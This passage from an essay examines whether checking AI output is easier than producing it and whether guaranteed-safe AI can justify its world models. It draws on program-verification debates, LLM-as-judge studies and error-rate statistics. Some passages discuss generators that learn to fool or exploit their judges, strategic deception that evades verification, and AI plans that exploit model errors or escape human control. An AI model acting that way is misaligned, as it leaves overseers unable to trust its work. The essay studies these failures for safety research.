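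In Duede's second case, from 2018, geophysicists trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow a large earthquake. They divided the earth's surface into tiles 5 kilometres across and measured how well each method ranked the tiles by likelihood of an aftershock. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every tile with an aftershock ranks above every tile without one. The existing theory scored 0.583 and the network 0.85. The geophysicists then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation. Duede argues that these quantities improve the theory because they fit the physics and predict better, and that neither reason depends on the network.

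In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a simple statistical formula with two fitted numbers predicts the aftershocks as well as the network, which had more than 13,000. This undermines the case as an example of what deep learning can achieve, since a far simpler search would have worked. Duede's distinction still holds, because the three quantities predict equally well however they were found.

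The two cases still differ in a way that matters for his argument, because the theorem about knots can be proved, while a theory of where aftershocks fall has to be tested against earthquakes. Once the theorem is proved, its origin gives no further reason to believe it. But the earthquakes that suggested the three quantities can't also serve as an independent test of them, so anyone deciding how far to trust the improved theory has to know how it came about, at least well enough to pick earthquakes that played no part in it.

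### Where the asymmetry fails

Suppose the water company wants to prove that *no* setting of its 30 valves obeys all the rules. A single working setting would refute the claim, but no equally short kind of proof is known to work in every case where the claim is true. The company might have to check all 1.07 billion settings. Safety claims have the same form, because they state that no course of events leads to harm. The tank does have a short safety proof, because the induction covers every course of events at once, but a more complicated system may not have one.

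John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives an extreme example. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves related limits both for finding true statements about what a program does and for checking statements that someone supplies. But it also makes precise the sense in which finding them is harder.

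These limits apply to a checker that must give a verdict on every candidate, but a checker can refuse candidates it can't judge. Defenders of the asymmetry reply to Wentworth that if they can't tell whether a program stops, they will send it back and ask for a clearer one. Proof-carrying code systems likewise reject every program that arrives without a proof. This approach also rejects some safe programs, and for a difficult enough task there may be no acceptable program with a proof that anyone can find.

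The asymmetry also helps little if the test is for the wrong property. The tank's specification says only that the water must never stand above 5 metres. A controller that never opens the valve meets it, and the synthesis loop could have returned that controller in the first round. Buzzard's count of mismatched Lean theorems showed that a kernel doesn't detect this kind of mistake. *Grading the Graders* (2026) adds that when a language model writes the formal statements, the only assurance that they are correct and cover all the cases comes from the model.

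Writing the test is itself a generation task, and models make mistakes in it that they might not make as judges. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asks language models to list all the acceptable answers to a problem, and the models silently omit some, much as people can recognise a name they cannot recall. A checker with an incomplete list of good answers will reject some good work, and one with an incomplete list of hazards will approve something dangerous.

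Finally, judging an answer may take the same knowledge as producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, more or less requires adding them. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has one language model argue for an answer while another decides whether to accept it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the verdicts were hardly better than chance because the judging model lacked the necessary knowledge. A kernel avoids this problem because each step of a formal proof contains everything the kernel needs to check it, whereas an expert's opinion in ordinary language leaves out most of the expertise behind it.

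### The dispute over evaluation and generation

AI researchers disagree about how often these failures occur in the work they most want to hand over to AI. Jan Leike, who led alignment teams at OpenAI and later Anthropic, listed "evaluation is easier than generation" among five reasons for optimism in a 2022 post (reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*). In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) supports the principle with everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and a buyer can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. He allows exceptions, such as some tasks in cryptography, but thinks the principle holds for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

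Leike accepts that people need help to evaluate some tasks. They are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if an AI assistant points to a line and names an input that makes it fail, they can confirm the bug fairly easily. People could then use assistants they have learned to trust on easier tasks to evaluate harder ones, and repeat the process for still harder tasks. He proposes testing such assistance by planting a subtle flaw in an answer and measuring whether evaluators find it more often with help. In an earlier experiment, people found more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. He acknowledges that flaws people plant may be easier to find than those a capable AI would leave.

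Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a stronger claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that people could check an AI's contributions to alignment. Christiano writes that in practical research "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He reports this from experience and gives little argument for it there.

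By contrast, Wentworth expects in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that many of the things he has bought, such as his keyboard and refrigerator, have flaws he never noticed. If buyers can't verify a refrigerator, he sees little hope of delegating alignment research to an AI and checking the results. Defenders reply that he has changed the claim from "verification is easier than generation" to "verification is easy". They argue that a buyer who overlooks a fault in a refrigerator would have even more trouble building a better one.

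The reply is correct, but it concedes the point that matters most for safety, which is that a check can be easier than doing the work and still not be good enough to rely on. Wentworth adds that a single property is enough to cause trouble if survival depends on it and nobody can verify it, and he suggests strategic deception as a candidate. His opponents answer that deception takes many forms, some of which people can detect, and that each detected case is evidence about the training process that produced it. This evidence helps more if the developers stop and change the process than if they only discard the systems they caught.

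One objection in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's posts, is that developers who reward research for looking promising to a reviewer also reward research that fools the reviewer. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires verifiers to stay robust when a generator is trained against them, as well as to be sound and use few resources. It finds such verifiers only where there are formal rules, as in proofs, program execution and games.

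A simulation in the same paper shows what an imperfect judge costs even if nobody is trying to fool it. Suppose the quality of the candidates follows a bell curve, and the judge's scores have a correlation $\rho$ with their true quality. Picking the candidate with the highest score out of $N$ then gives an expected gain of

$$\rho \, \mathbb{E}[\max\nolimits_N],$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\max_N]$ is the gain with a perfect judge. With 4,096 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the simulated gain was 50.2 per cent of what a perfect judge would have achieved. In this model more candidates always help. In experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in 2023, by contrast, the score from a learned judge kept rising under optimisation while true quality rose at first and then fell. The generator had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

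In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei ranks tasks by how hard they are to verify and predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He considers a task easy to train on if people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and one can rank solutions by how good they are. His evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But he notes that a benchmark rarely becomes popular unless it meets the first four conditions, so benchmarks are weak evidence about tasks that don't.

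Wei's most useful observation is that people can make verification easier by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes a maths problem trivial to check, and good tests make a program easier to check. He also describes cases where verification is harder than coming up with an idea, as it is for many scientific hypotheses. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

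Leike has since become more optimistic about alignment overall, but not because of progress on tasks that are hard to judge. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he reports that his team spent much of 2025 on supervising "hard fuzzy tasks" and made little progress. He points out that people can still read and understand what current models produce, and expects that many present methods will no longer work the same way once they can't. He hopes much of alignment research can be made measurable before then.

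### How well language models judge

The dispute is partly about people judging AI, but developers increasingly have language models judge their own or each other's work, and researchers have measured how well the models do this. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model that fails once may succeed on another attempt. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, making five attempts instead of one raises the chance of at least one success by 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. The extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the one that worked.

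Buvanesh and colleagues had two smaller open models write 128 solutions to each problem in a set covering mathematics, programming and puzzles, and then pick the best of their own solutions. Their method shuffles the solutions into groups of four, has the model score each group together, and averages the scores over several rounds. It mostly did better than earlier methods. But the 128 solutions still included a correct one more often than the model picked a correct one, by 14.3 percentage points on average.

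They also explain why more computing power doesn't close the gap. Let $p$ be the probability that the model ranks a particular wrong solution at least as high as a particular right one. This probability splits into two parts:

$$p = p^2 + p(1 - p).$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If $p = 0.7$, they are 0.49 and 0.21. Averaging more judgements from the same judge reduces the variance by making the ranking more consistent, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes reliably. The wrong solution can then win every time, in which case the bias is 1 and the variance 0. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with enough computing power, bias would account for 91 to 99 per cent of the remaining errors.

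Getting better at solving problems doesn't necessarily make a model a better judge either. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained copies of three small models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions. They then had every copy judge solutions from a different model:

| Model size (parameters) | Correct verdicts before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
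|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to judge also made the models about as good at solving problems as training to solve did. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves solving, but not the reverse. That holds for the two smaller models, but training to solve made the largest one a better judge, almost as good as the copy trained to judge. Three models are too few to show whether the pattern disappears as models get larger.

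Models tend to be better at judging plain facts than at generating them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease, so that no model could have seen them in earlier training. They trained eight open models on sentences stating these facts, then tested whether the models could supply the answer or only confirm it. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and further training on unrelated material damaged their ability to produce it much more than their ability to confirm it. On real data, larger commercial models could likewise judge some old basketball scores that they could not recall, but they had difficulty both recalling and judging winning lottery numbers, which hardly anyone writes about.

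Then Davidson and colleagues changed the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answer when asked for one, but they also kept confirming the old answer, because the training sentences didn't include the fact that it was now false. If the engineers replaced the tank's inlet pipe and told such a model only the new filling rate, it could state the new rate correctly and still approve an equation that used the old one.

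## The argument that checking cannot reach the world model

When the engineers replace the inlet pipe, the old certificates remain correct proofs about the old equation, but they no longer apply to the tank. The verifier can't notice this, because it takes the equation as given. A sceptic can turn the example into a general argument against guaranteed-safe AI:

1. A certificate covers only what follows from the world model.
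2. The adequacy of the model is not a theorem.
3. No rule supplies the right variables and mechanisms.
4. Therefore, building the model belongs to the context of discovery, and checking cannot reach it.

The best-known defences of the first two premises come from a dispute in the 1980s and 1990s about computer programs and simulations. The third premise applies Popper's view of new ideas to models. None of the writers who defend these premises states the whole argument, and most reject its conclusion.

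### What a proof of correctness covers

On 5 October 1960 the radar at the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising moon, and the station signalled that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who assessed the threat doubted the warning because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader was in New York.

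Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that a proof that the station's software was correct would not have prevented the alarm. Such a proof shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. But people write both the program and the specification in terms of the same model, so the proof only shows that two descriptions agree. If the model omits the moon, the proof can still succeed. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

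Even the agreement may be worth little. Smith imagines a specification that requires a program to return two numbers whose product is the input. A program can provably meet this specification by always returning 1 and the input, but anyone who enters 14 presumably wants 2 and 7. If the specification's author then rules out 1, the program could return −1 and −14.

In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) accepts proofs about algorithms, which are abstract structures. But he argues that a program in a computer's memory is part of a physical system, and that people can find out how physical systems behave only by experience. He concludes that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

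Fetzer was attacking Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, who had written that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), a furious letter from ten researchers, replied that Fetzer had set up a "straw man", since the field did not promise absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare had promised exactly that. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive, from relative verification, which is not, and held that only relative verification applies to physical systems.

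The two sides agreed more than they seemed to. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". The blogger egdaylight quotes this alongside Smith's words.

The logician Jon Barwise tried to settle the quarrel in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, where he accuses both sides of confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. A theorem about the model carries over to the world if the model fits, and usually nobody can prove that it fits. The same is true of all applied mathematics, which people still use successfully. Barwise considers models of computers better than most, since people built the machines and understand them. He worries much more about models of the computer's surroundings and users, and calls modelling the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison.

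A reader then complained that Barwise had misquoted Hoare, who had limited his claim to the consequences of running a program "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" can mean the real surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Hoare's claim is reasonable for a model, but someone still has to find out what the real surroundings are, and the program's text doesn't contain that information.

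Two later replies limit the scope of Fetzer's argument. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that any program, even one running on a real machine, provably meets a specification that is always true. This refutes the claim that no physical program can be verified, but such a guarantee has no practical use. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. The developers of seL4, a fully verified operating-system kernel, still test the proof's assumptions, the code's speed, and whether the interface is the one they intended.

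None of these replies undermines the first premise. Dalrymple and colleagues build it into their definition, which requires a guarantee "with respect to the world model".

### Whether anyone can prove a model adequate

Smith pictures the model between the program and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but he writes that "we have no theory of this right-hand side relationship" between the model and the world. Running a simulation doesn't help, because the simulation is built from the same model.

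*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) supports the second premise with models of groundwater, which officials were using to judge whether nuclear waste would be safe under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The paper gives several reasons why nobody can prove that a model of a natural system is true.

One argument is that natural systems are open, so something outside the description can always interfere. In the example given, an author says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete rather than false, much like an equation for a tank that leaves out rain.

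The data are also never complete. A groundwater model needs a value for how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but geologists can measure this in only a few places. If they drilled enough holes to measure it everywhere, the holes would change how the water flows.

Several models can also fit the same data, sometimes because two errors cancel out. Suppose a fully open valve really adds 12 centimetres a minute while the drain removes 2. The records show a rise of 10 centimetres, which matches the engineers' equation because it assumes that the valve adds 10 and the drain removes nothing. If leaves then block the drain, a controller that the verifier has approved may open the valve fully at 4.9 metres, and the water will reach 5.02 metres a minute later.

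Finally, a good match with the past doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater models' predictions some years later. None of the models had predicted accurately. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or it had changed in a way they hadn't expected.

Oreskes and colleagues conclude that verifying or validating such a model is impossible, partly because they take "validation" to mean establishing that a model represents the real system accurately. Engineers often use the word to mean gathering evidence that the model fits. Oreskes and colleagues call this confirmation, and they think it is possible but always partial. More numerous and more varied observations make it more probable that the model has no serious flaw. This difference in usage may explain some of the confusion that Rykiel (1996) found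 among ecologists, some of whom called validation essential and others impossible.

The philosopher Wendy Parker objects that scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a purpose, rather than whether it is true. *Model Evaluation* (2020) points out that scientists usually know from the start that a model is false, because they have deliberately simplified it. In the stronger of Parker's two definitions, a model is adequate for a purpose if people who use it in a certain way, in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose. For example, a storm-surge model is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center can use it to predict, up to 48 hours ahead, whether the sea will rise above a dangerous level.

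This standard is much easier to meet, but a mathematical proof alone still can't show that a model meets it, because whether the forecasts come true depends on the coast. Parker's definition also makes adequacy depend on who or what is using the model. Suppose the tank's valve sticks if it opens and shuts quickly. The equation may have been adequate for years because the old controller moved the valve slowly. A new controller that moves it every minute could make the same equation inadequate, although neither the tank nor the specification has changed.

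### Which premise carries the weight

The third premise is plausible, at least if a rule means a procedure that is sure to find every relevant variable. BACON could introduce a new property only for something that already had a label, and nothing in Hanson's schema would lead the engineers to suspect buckling walls. But the conclusion doesn't follow from it. No rule led Alpöge and Claude to their proof of the Riemann hypothesis, yet independent kernels could check it. If people could check only what they had found by rule, they could check hardly any interesting proofs.

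The argument also holds without the third premise. Even if a program reliably listed the variables that matter for most water tanks, the engineers would still have to find out whether its list was complete for their own tank, and they couldn't do that by proof alone.

So the argument depends on the second premise. Smith explains that mathematics is different because its subject matter is itself a world of models and abstract structures. A kernel compares a proof with written rules, and it has full access to both. A verifier can't check a world model of a tank this way, because the model has to match the tank itself, which is not among the verifier's inputs.

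The third premise still makes the problem worse. A failed prediction may show that the equation is missing something without showing what. Engineers who have never thought of rain may also do all their tests on dry days, so no prediction fails. Overlooking a variable then weakens the check as well as the model.

The conclusion also treats two claims as one. Thinking of the equation belongs to the context of discovery, but whether the equation fits the tank is a question of justification, however anyone thought of it. Popper believed more firmly than most that no method produces new theories, yet he thought scientists could test such theories severely.

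| | (1) A certificate covers only the model | (2) Adequacy is not a theorem | (3) No rule supplies the model | (4) Checking cannot reach the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Yes | Yes | Does not say, but thinks every model leaves things out | No: experience can show how good a model is |
| Fetzer | Yes | Yes | Does not say | No: tests give inconclusive evidence |
| Oreskes and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Does not say, but thinks data never single out one model | No: observations can partly confirm it |
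| Popper | Does not discuss certificates | Yes, for any scientific theory | Yes | No: tests can refute it |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in effect | Hope that machine learning can help | No |

### Three meanings of "cannot reach"

The conclusion could mean that nobody can justify a world model at all. That claim requires rejecting all inductive evidence, as Popper did, and would apply to far more than AI. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Nobody has proved from logic alone that the theory fits real steel and rivers, but it would be odd to say that engineers have no reason to rely on it.

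The argument could instead mean that nobody can justify a world model by proof. This is true, apart from trivial cases like Ladkin's, but it is no objection to a proposal that already calls for evidence about the model as well as a proof within it.

The third possibility is that nobody can justify a world model strongly enough to support the guarantee people want. This objection is serious, and it has no general answer, because a guarantee that a tank won't overflow this afternoon needs much less evidence than a guarantee that an AI system will never cause a disaster. Fetzer (1990) himself ended up close to this position, writing that the question becomes how confident we need to be.

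If this reading is right, making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove the difficulty. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, found the same imbalance in computer simulations of physical events. They argue that people can check the code and its solutions with high confidence, but that validating the mathematical model is the major bottleneck.

### Where the error rate comes from

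Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. Their bound $(1-\epsilon)^n$ is the simplest example. Suppose that at each step, if the model has been right so far, it goes wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. Then

$$P(\text{right for } n \text{ steps}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(\text{right at } t \mid \text{right before } t) \ge (1-\epsilon)^n.$$

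While the model is right, the proof applies, so the system meets its specification with at least this probability. For 1,000 steps,

$$(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905, \qquad (1-0.000001)^{1000} \approx 0.999.$$

The errors needn't be independent. Even if $\epsilon$ only limits the probability of an error at each step considered separately, the probability of at least one error is at most $n\epsilon$, which still leaves guarantees of 0.900 and 0.999.

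The calculation is sound, but someone has to supply its starting value, $\epsilon$. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that "we have reason to believe" the model is wrong no more often than $\epsilon$.

The engineers could try to estimate $\epsilon$ from records. To guarantee 99.9 per cent safety over a year of one-minute steps, they need $\epsilon$ to be about 1.9 in a billion. That means knowing that the equation fails less than once in roughly a thousand years, and no tank has records that long.

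They could also calculate $\epsilon$ from the rates of more common events. Suppose heavy rain falls in one minute out of 10,000 and the drain is blocked in one minute out of 1,000. If these are independent, they coincide in one minute out of 10 million. But autumn storms also bring down leaves, which can block the drain. If the drain is blocked in a tenth of the minutes with heavy rain, the true rate is one in 100,000, a hundred times higher. Safety engineers use such calculations, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, but they have to know which events to include and how those events are connected.

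A third option is to spread one's confidence over many models. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss learning methods that estimate how probable each model is, given the data. When the models make different predictions, the user has reason to be cautious. But if they all leave out rain, they may all make the same wrong prediction. Critics of the approach pointed out in 2024 that a collection of neural networks can likewise share one misleading pattern.

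Defenders answered that people can be sure of part of a description without knowing the whole. Nobody could guess the floor plan of a building chosen at random, but it almost certainly has a door. This answer works in some cases. If the engineers can show that all the openings in the tank together let in at most 2 centimetres of water a minute, that limit covers rain, hoses and any other source they haven't thought of. It doesn't cover buckling walls, which raise the level without letting in any water.

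Whatever its source, $\epsilon$ may change when the controller changes. The sticking valve almost never caused trouble under the old controller, so an error rate from those years would be far too low for the new one. An AI system that searches for high-scoring plans may even favour plans that depend on the model's mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that safety specifications can diverge from what people want when an AI optimises for them, and the same reasoning applies to world models.

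The engineers' confidence in $\epsilon$ also limits the result. If they are 95 per cent sure that $\epsilon$ is at most one in a million, the guarantee for 1,000 steps falls from 0.999 to about $0.95 \times 0.999$, or 0.949. Making $\epsilon$ smaller would then hardly help unless they also became more sure of the bound.

### Leaving hard parts open, or deriving them from physics

Some things, such as people, are too complicated to predict at all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling them with nondeterminism. The model lists everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe whatever the person does. The tank equation already treats the drain this way.

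This reply is strong when the set of possibilities is wide enough to include what really happens but narrow enough for a proof. The drain is an easy case because at worst it does nothing. For people, there is often no such set. A chatbot can't be proved harmless if the model allows its users to respond to any message by hurting someone. To get a useful guarantee, the modellers would have to exclude some human behaviour, and they would then need evidence that people won't behave that way.

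A more ambitious reply is to prove that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification should also require the system to stay within conditions where the known laws are accurate. They expect the main difficulty to be the enormous computation required. They hope to reduce it by building models in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and a molecule as made of atoms.

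Such a proof would rule out many mistakes in the simplified equation. It might show, for instance, that the equation assumes rigid walls. But the engineers can't learn about the strength of the walls, leaves in the drain or the neighbour's hose from the laws of physics, so they would still have to inspect the tank. Oreskes and colleagues found this kind of information incomplete in every groundwater model.

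### Assumptions, dangerous plans and chess

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the objection applies to every safety method, because any method relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. They argue that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world accurately enough to ensure that a system is safe, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

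The first part is right, and it is an advantage. An engineer who reads the tank equation can see that it has no term for rain, which she could not see in a neural network's weights. But this only shows that guaranteed-safe AI is no worse off than its rivals. If all the available methods rest on weak evidence, even the one that states its assumptions most clearly may not justify a strong guarantee.

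The second part is less convincing. Smith notes that people usually accept programs because they have worked reliably for a long time, and regards a proof as "at best added insurance". That kind of trust also assumes that conditions won't change much, but it doesn't require anyone to write an accurate model. Without a model, however, people can't get a quantitative guarantee for situations that nobody has tried.

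Another reply, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that in many scenarios where humans lose control of an AI system, the system carries out complicated plans very reliably. They infer that if an AI can be that dangerous, the world must be predictable enough for someone to build a sufficiently accurate model of it.

This counts against the claim that the world is too chaotic to model, but it doesn't show that people could have a model they can use. The AI's predictions might depend on a learned internal model that nobody can read. Carrying out a plan also takes less knowledge of the world than guaranteeing safety does. Someone can row down a river by watching the water and correcting course, without knowing the currents elsewhere, but a proof that no boat will ever hit a rock has to cover the whole river. And an incompetent AI can cause an accident without any reliable plan, as a bad controller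 can flood a garden.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that it may be easier to write an understandable world model than an understandable AI. A world model can be simpler than a policy, the rules by which an AI acts, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

The tank fits this pattern, with a one-line equation and a controller that may have millions of weights. But chess is a very favourable example, because people invented its rules and a correct list of them is therefore adequate by definition. In other fields, the controller can be simpler than the world model. A thermostat's rule is far simpler than any model of the weather, the house and the people who open its windows. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is an empirical question which is easier in a given field.

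In a variation on the example, a neural network learns the rules from recorded games instead of being given them, and people estimate how often the network gets a move wrong. They could then prove that, under the learned rules, a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. Defenders who proposed this admitted that the program might steer towards positions where the learned rules are wrong, so they would keep comparing those rules with the actual game and stop the program at the first mismatch.

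Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same precaution for real systems. If observations contradict the world model, a trustworthy backup should take over and bring the system to a safe state. They would also run some systems only for a fixed period before verifying them again, which reduces $n$ in the bound. Both measures are sensible, but they work only if there is time to react. A monitor that detects the rain when the water is already at 5 metres is too late, so the engineers would have to keep the water lower from the start. How much lower depends on how fast the level could rise, which is another assumption about the world.

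### How clever the model has to be

In 2024, some critics doubted that people could build the necessary world models, even with vast help from AI. Suppose an AI writes software, and the specification forbids hidden flaws that attackers could exploit. If the world model can't distinguish such flaws from harmless code, a cautious verifier has to reject everything. The critics argued that a model that can distinguish them probably needs to be nearly as intelligent as the AI that wrote the code. A model that detailed might also be too slow to run, and even harder to prove anything about.

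Defenders replied that the model only has to predict what matters to the specification. Engineers don't have to model the climate to prove that a bridge design will withstand an earthquake of a given strength. With a detailed enough model of the human body, one might prove that a new drug isn't poisonous, even if the AI that designed the drug knows about many other subjects.

The critics answered that the few quantities in a specification can depend on almost anything else, just as the water level depends on the neighbour's hose. They also answered that people can check bridges with existing tools. To justify the new approach, its supporters need tasks that are too hard for those tools but simple enough to model.

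The drug example might be one, but it relies on a model of the body that doesn't exist yet. The defenders' case is stronger where people can change the surroundings to suit the model. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that handwritten models have worked where engineers know or can control the environment, as with aircraft controllers. The tank's owners could fit a lid, fence off the garden and install a larger overflow pipe. The same equation would then be adequate, because fewer things could interfere with the water. This is much harder for an AI system that advises millions of people, since its purpose is to influence what they do.

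## What tests of a world model can establish

A lid and a fence reduce what can interfere with the tank, but the engineers still need evidence that the equation fits the tank. They can compare the equation's predictions with records or experiments, check it against published models, show it to experts, ask other people to model the same tank, and keep checking it while the controller runs. Any of these tests can expose a bad model, but they miss different mistakes.

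### Withheld data and the rule of three

The easiest test is to withhold some records while building the model, then check whether it predicts them. This exposes a model fitted too closely to particular records. For example, the quadratic formula that fitted three invented planets would have failed on a fourth. But if all the records, including the withheld ones, come from a dry summer, an equation that leaves out rain will still pass.

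Even a perfect score leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. Suppose the model passes $n$ tests in a row, and each test independently has the same unknown probability $p$ of revealing a failure. The chance of seeing no failures is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 per cent bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

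Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3 per cent, but not one of 2 per cent.

The engineers need about three million trials without a failure to bound the failure rate at one in a million. If every minute at the tank counted as a trial, these would take 5.7 years. The guarantee of 99.9 per cent safety over a year required an error rate of about 1.9 in a billion, so they would need about 3,000 years of perfect records.

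Dalrymple and colleagues write that a car that drives a million miles safely, without help from a test driver, probably fails less than once in a million miles. The test supports this figure with only 63 per cent confidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound is three failures per million miles.

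O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, notes that the rule also requires independent trials and a constant probability. Minutes at the tank are not independent, because a storm lasts for hours. If a whole day counts as one trial, 5.7 years provide only about 2,080 trials, so the engineers can't rule out a failure rate of one day in 700.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that when test runs may be correlated, a record with no failures can justify less confidence in the software than a record with some. Many successes in a row may occur because the software is reliable, or only because the test runs resembled one another.

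### When the AI changes the conditions

The failure rate that a test measures is an average over situations:

$$p = \sum_s P(s)\,f(s),$$

where $P(s)$ is how often situation $s$ occurs and $f(s)$ is how often the model fails in it. A controller can change $P(s)$ even if every $f(s)$ stays the same.

Suppose the valve sticks in one of every 100 hours when the controller moves it quickly, and never otherwise. The old controller moved it quickly in one hour out of 10,000, so the equation failed in one hour out of a million. Records from many identical tanks could have established that rate. If a new controller moves the valve quickly in half of all hours, the equation fails in one hour out of 200, 5,000 times as often.

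Other people may also change their behavior in response to the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and a safety record from before that change would no longer hold. They add that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so one should assume that conditions will shift. The AI itself may change too, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence for a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software.

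The engineers could instead bound $f(s)$ separately for each kind of situation, and those bounds would still hold if the controller changed how often each kind occurs. But if the engineers divide three million trials equally among 100 kinds, each kind gets 30,000 trials, and the bound for each is only one in 10,000. They also have to list the kinds in advance, and the AI may create a situation that isn't on the list.

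### Two models that fit the same records

More records don't help when two models make the same predictions about all of them. Let $X$ be the pressure in the water main and $Y$ the level in the tank, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. High pressure might fill the tank faster, or a full tank might draw less water and so let the pressure rise. The two models are

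$$\text{A: } X = U,\quad Y = 0.8X + 0.6V \qquad\qquad \text{B: } Y = V,\quad X = 0.8Y + 0.6U,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are independent standard normal noise. In both models $X$ and $Y$ have variance 1, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, and they produce exactly the same joint distribution. Someone who looks up the days on which the pressure happened to be 2 should find an average level of 1.6, whichever model is right. Even a billion withheld records couldn't tell the models apart.

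Suppose the engineers install a pump and set the pressure to 2 themselves. This replaces the equation for $X$ with $X = 2$ and doesn't change the equation for $Y$. In model A, the expected level is $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$. In model B, the level doesn't depend on the pressure, so the expected level is 0.

Ten such experiments would nearly always be enough to tell whether A or B is right, which no amount of passive observation could do. Their results should average about 1.6 ± 0.2 if A is right and about 0 ± 0.3 if B is right.

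This matters for any AI that acts, because its actions are interventions. If the engineers let a controller set the pressure, they need to know what setting it does, and records from before the pump was installed don't show that. But experiments cover only the conditions that people try, and nobody can deliberately cause a financial crisis to test a model of the world economy.

### Published models and expert readers

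The test for Level 2 world models is comparison with published models. This can reveal that a machine-learned system for producing models has missed a well-known effect, such as deeper water pushing back against the inlet. But if the system learned from the same literature, its agreement with that literature is weak evidence that its models are correct, and it may have copied the literature's mistakes.

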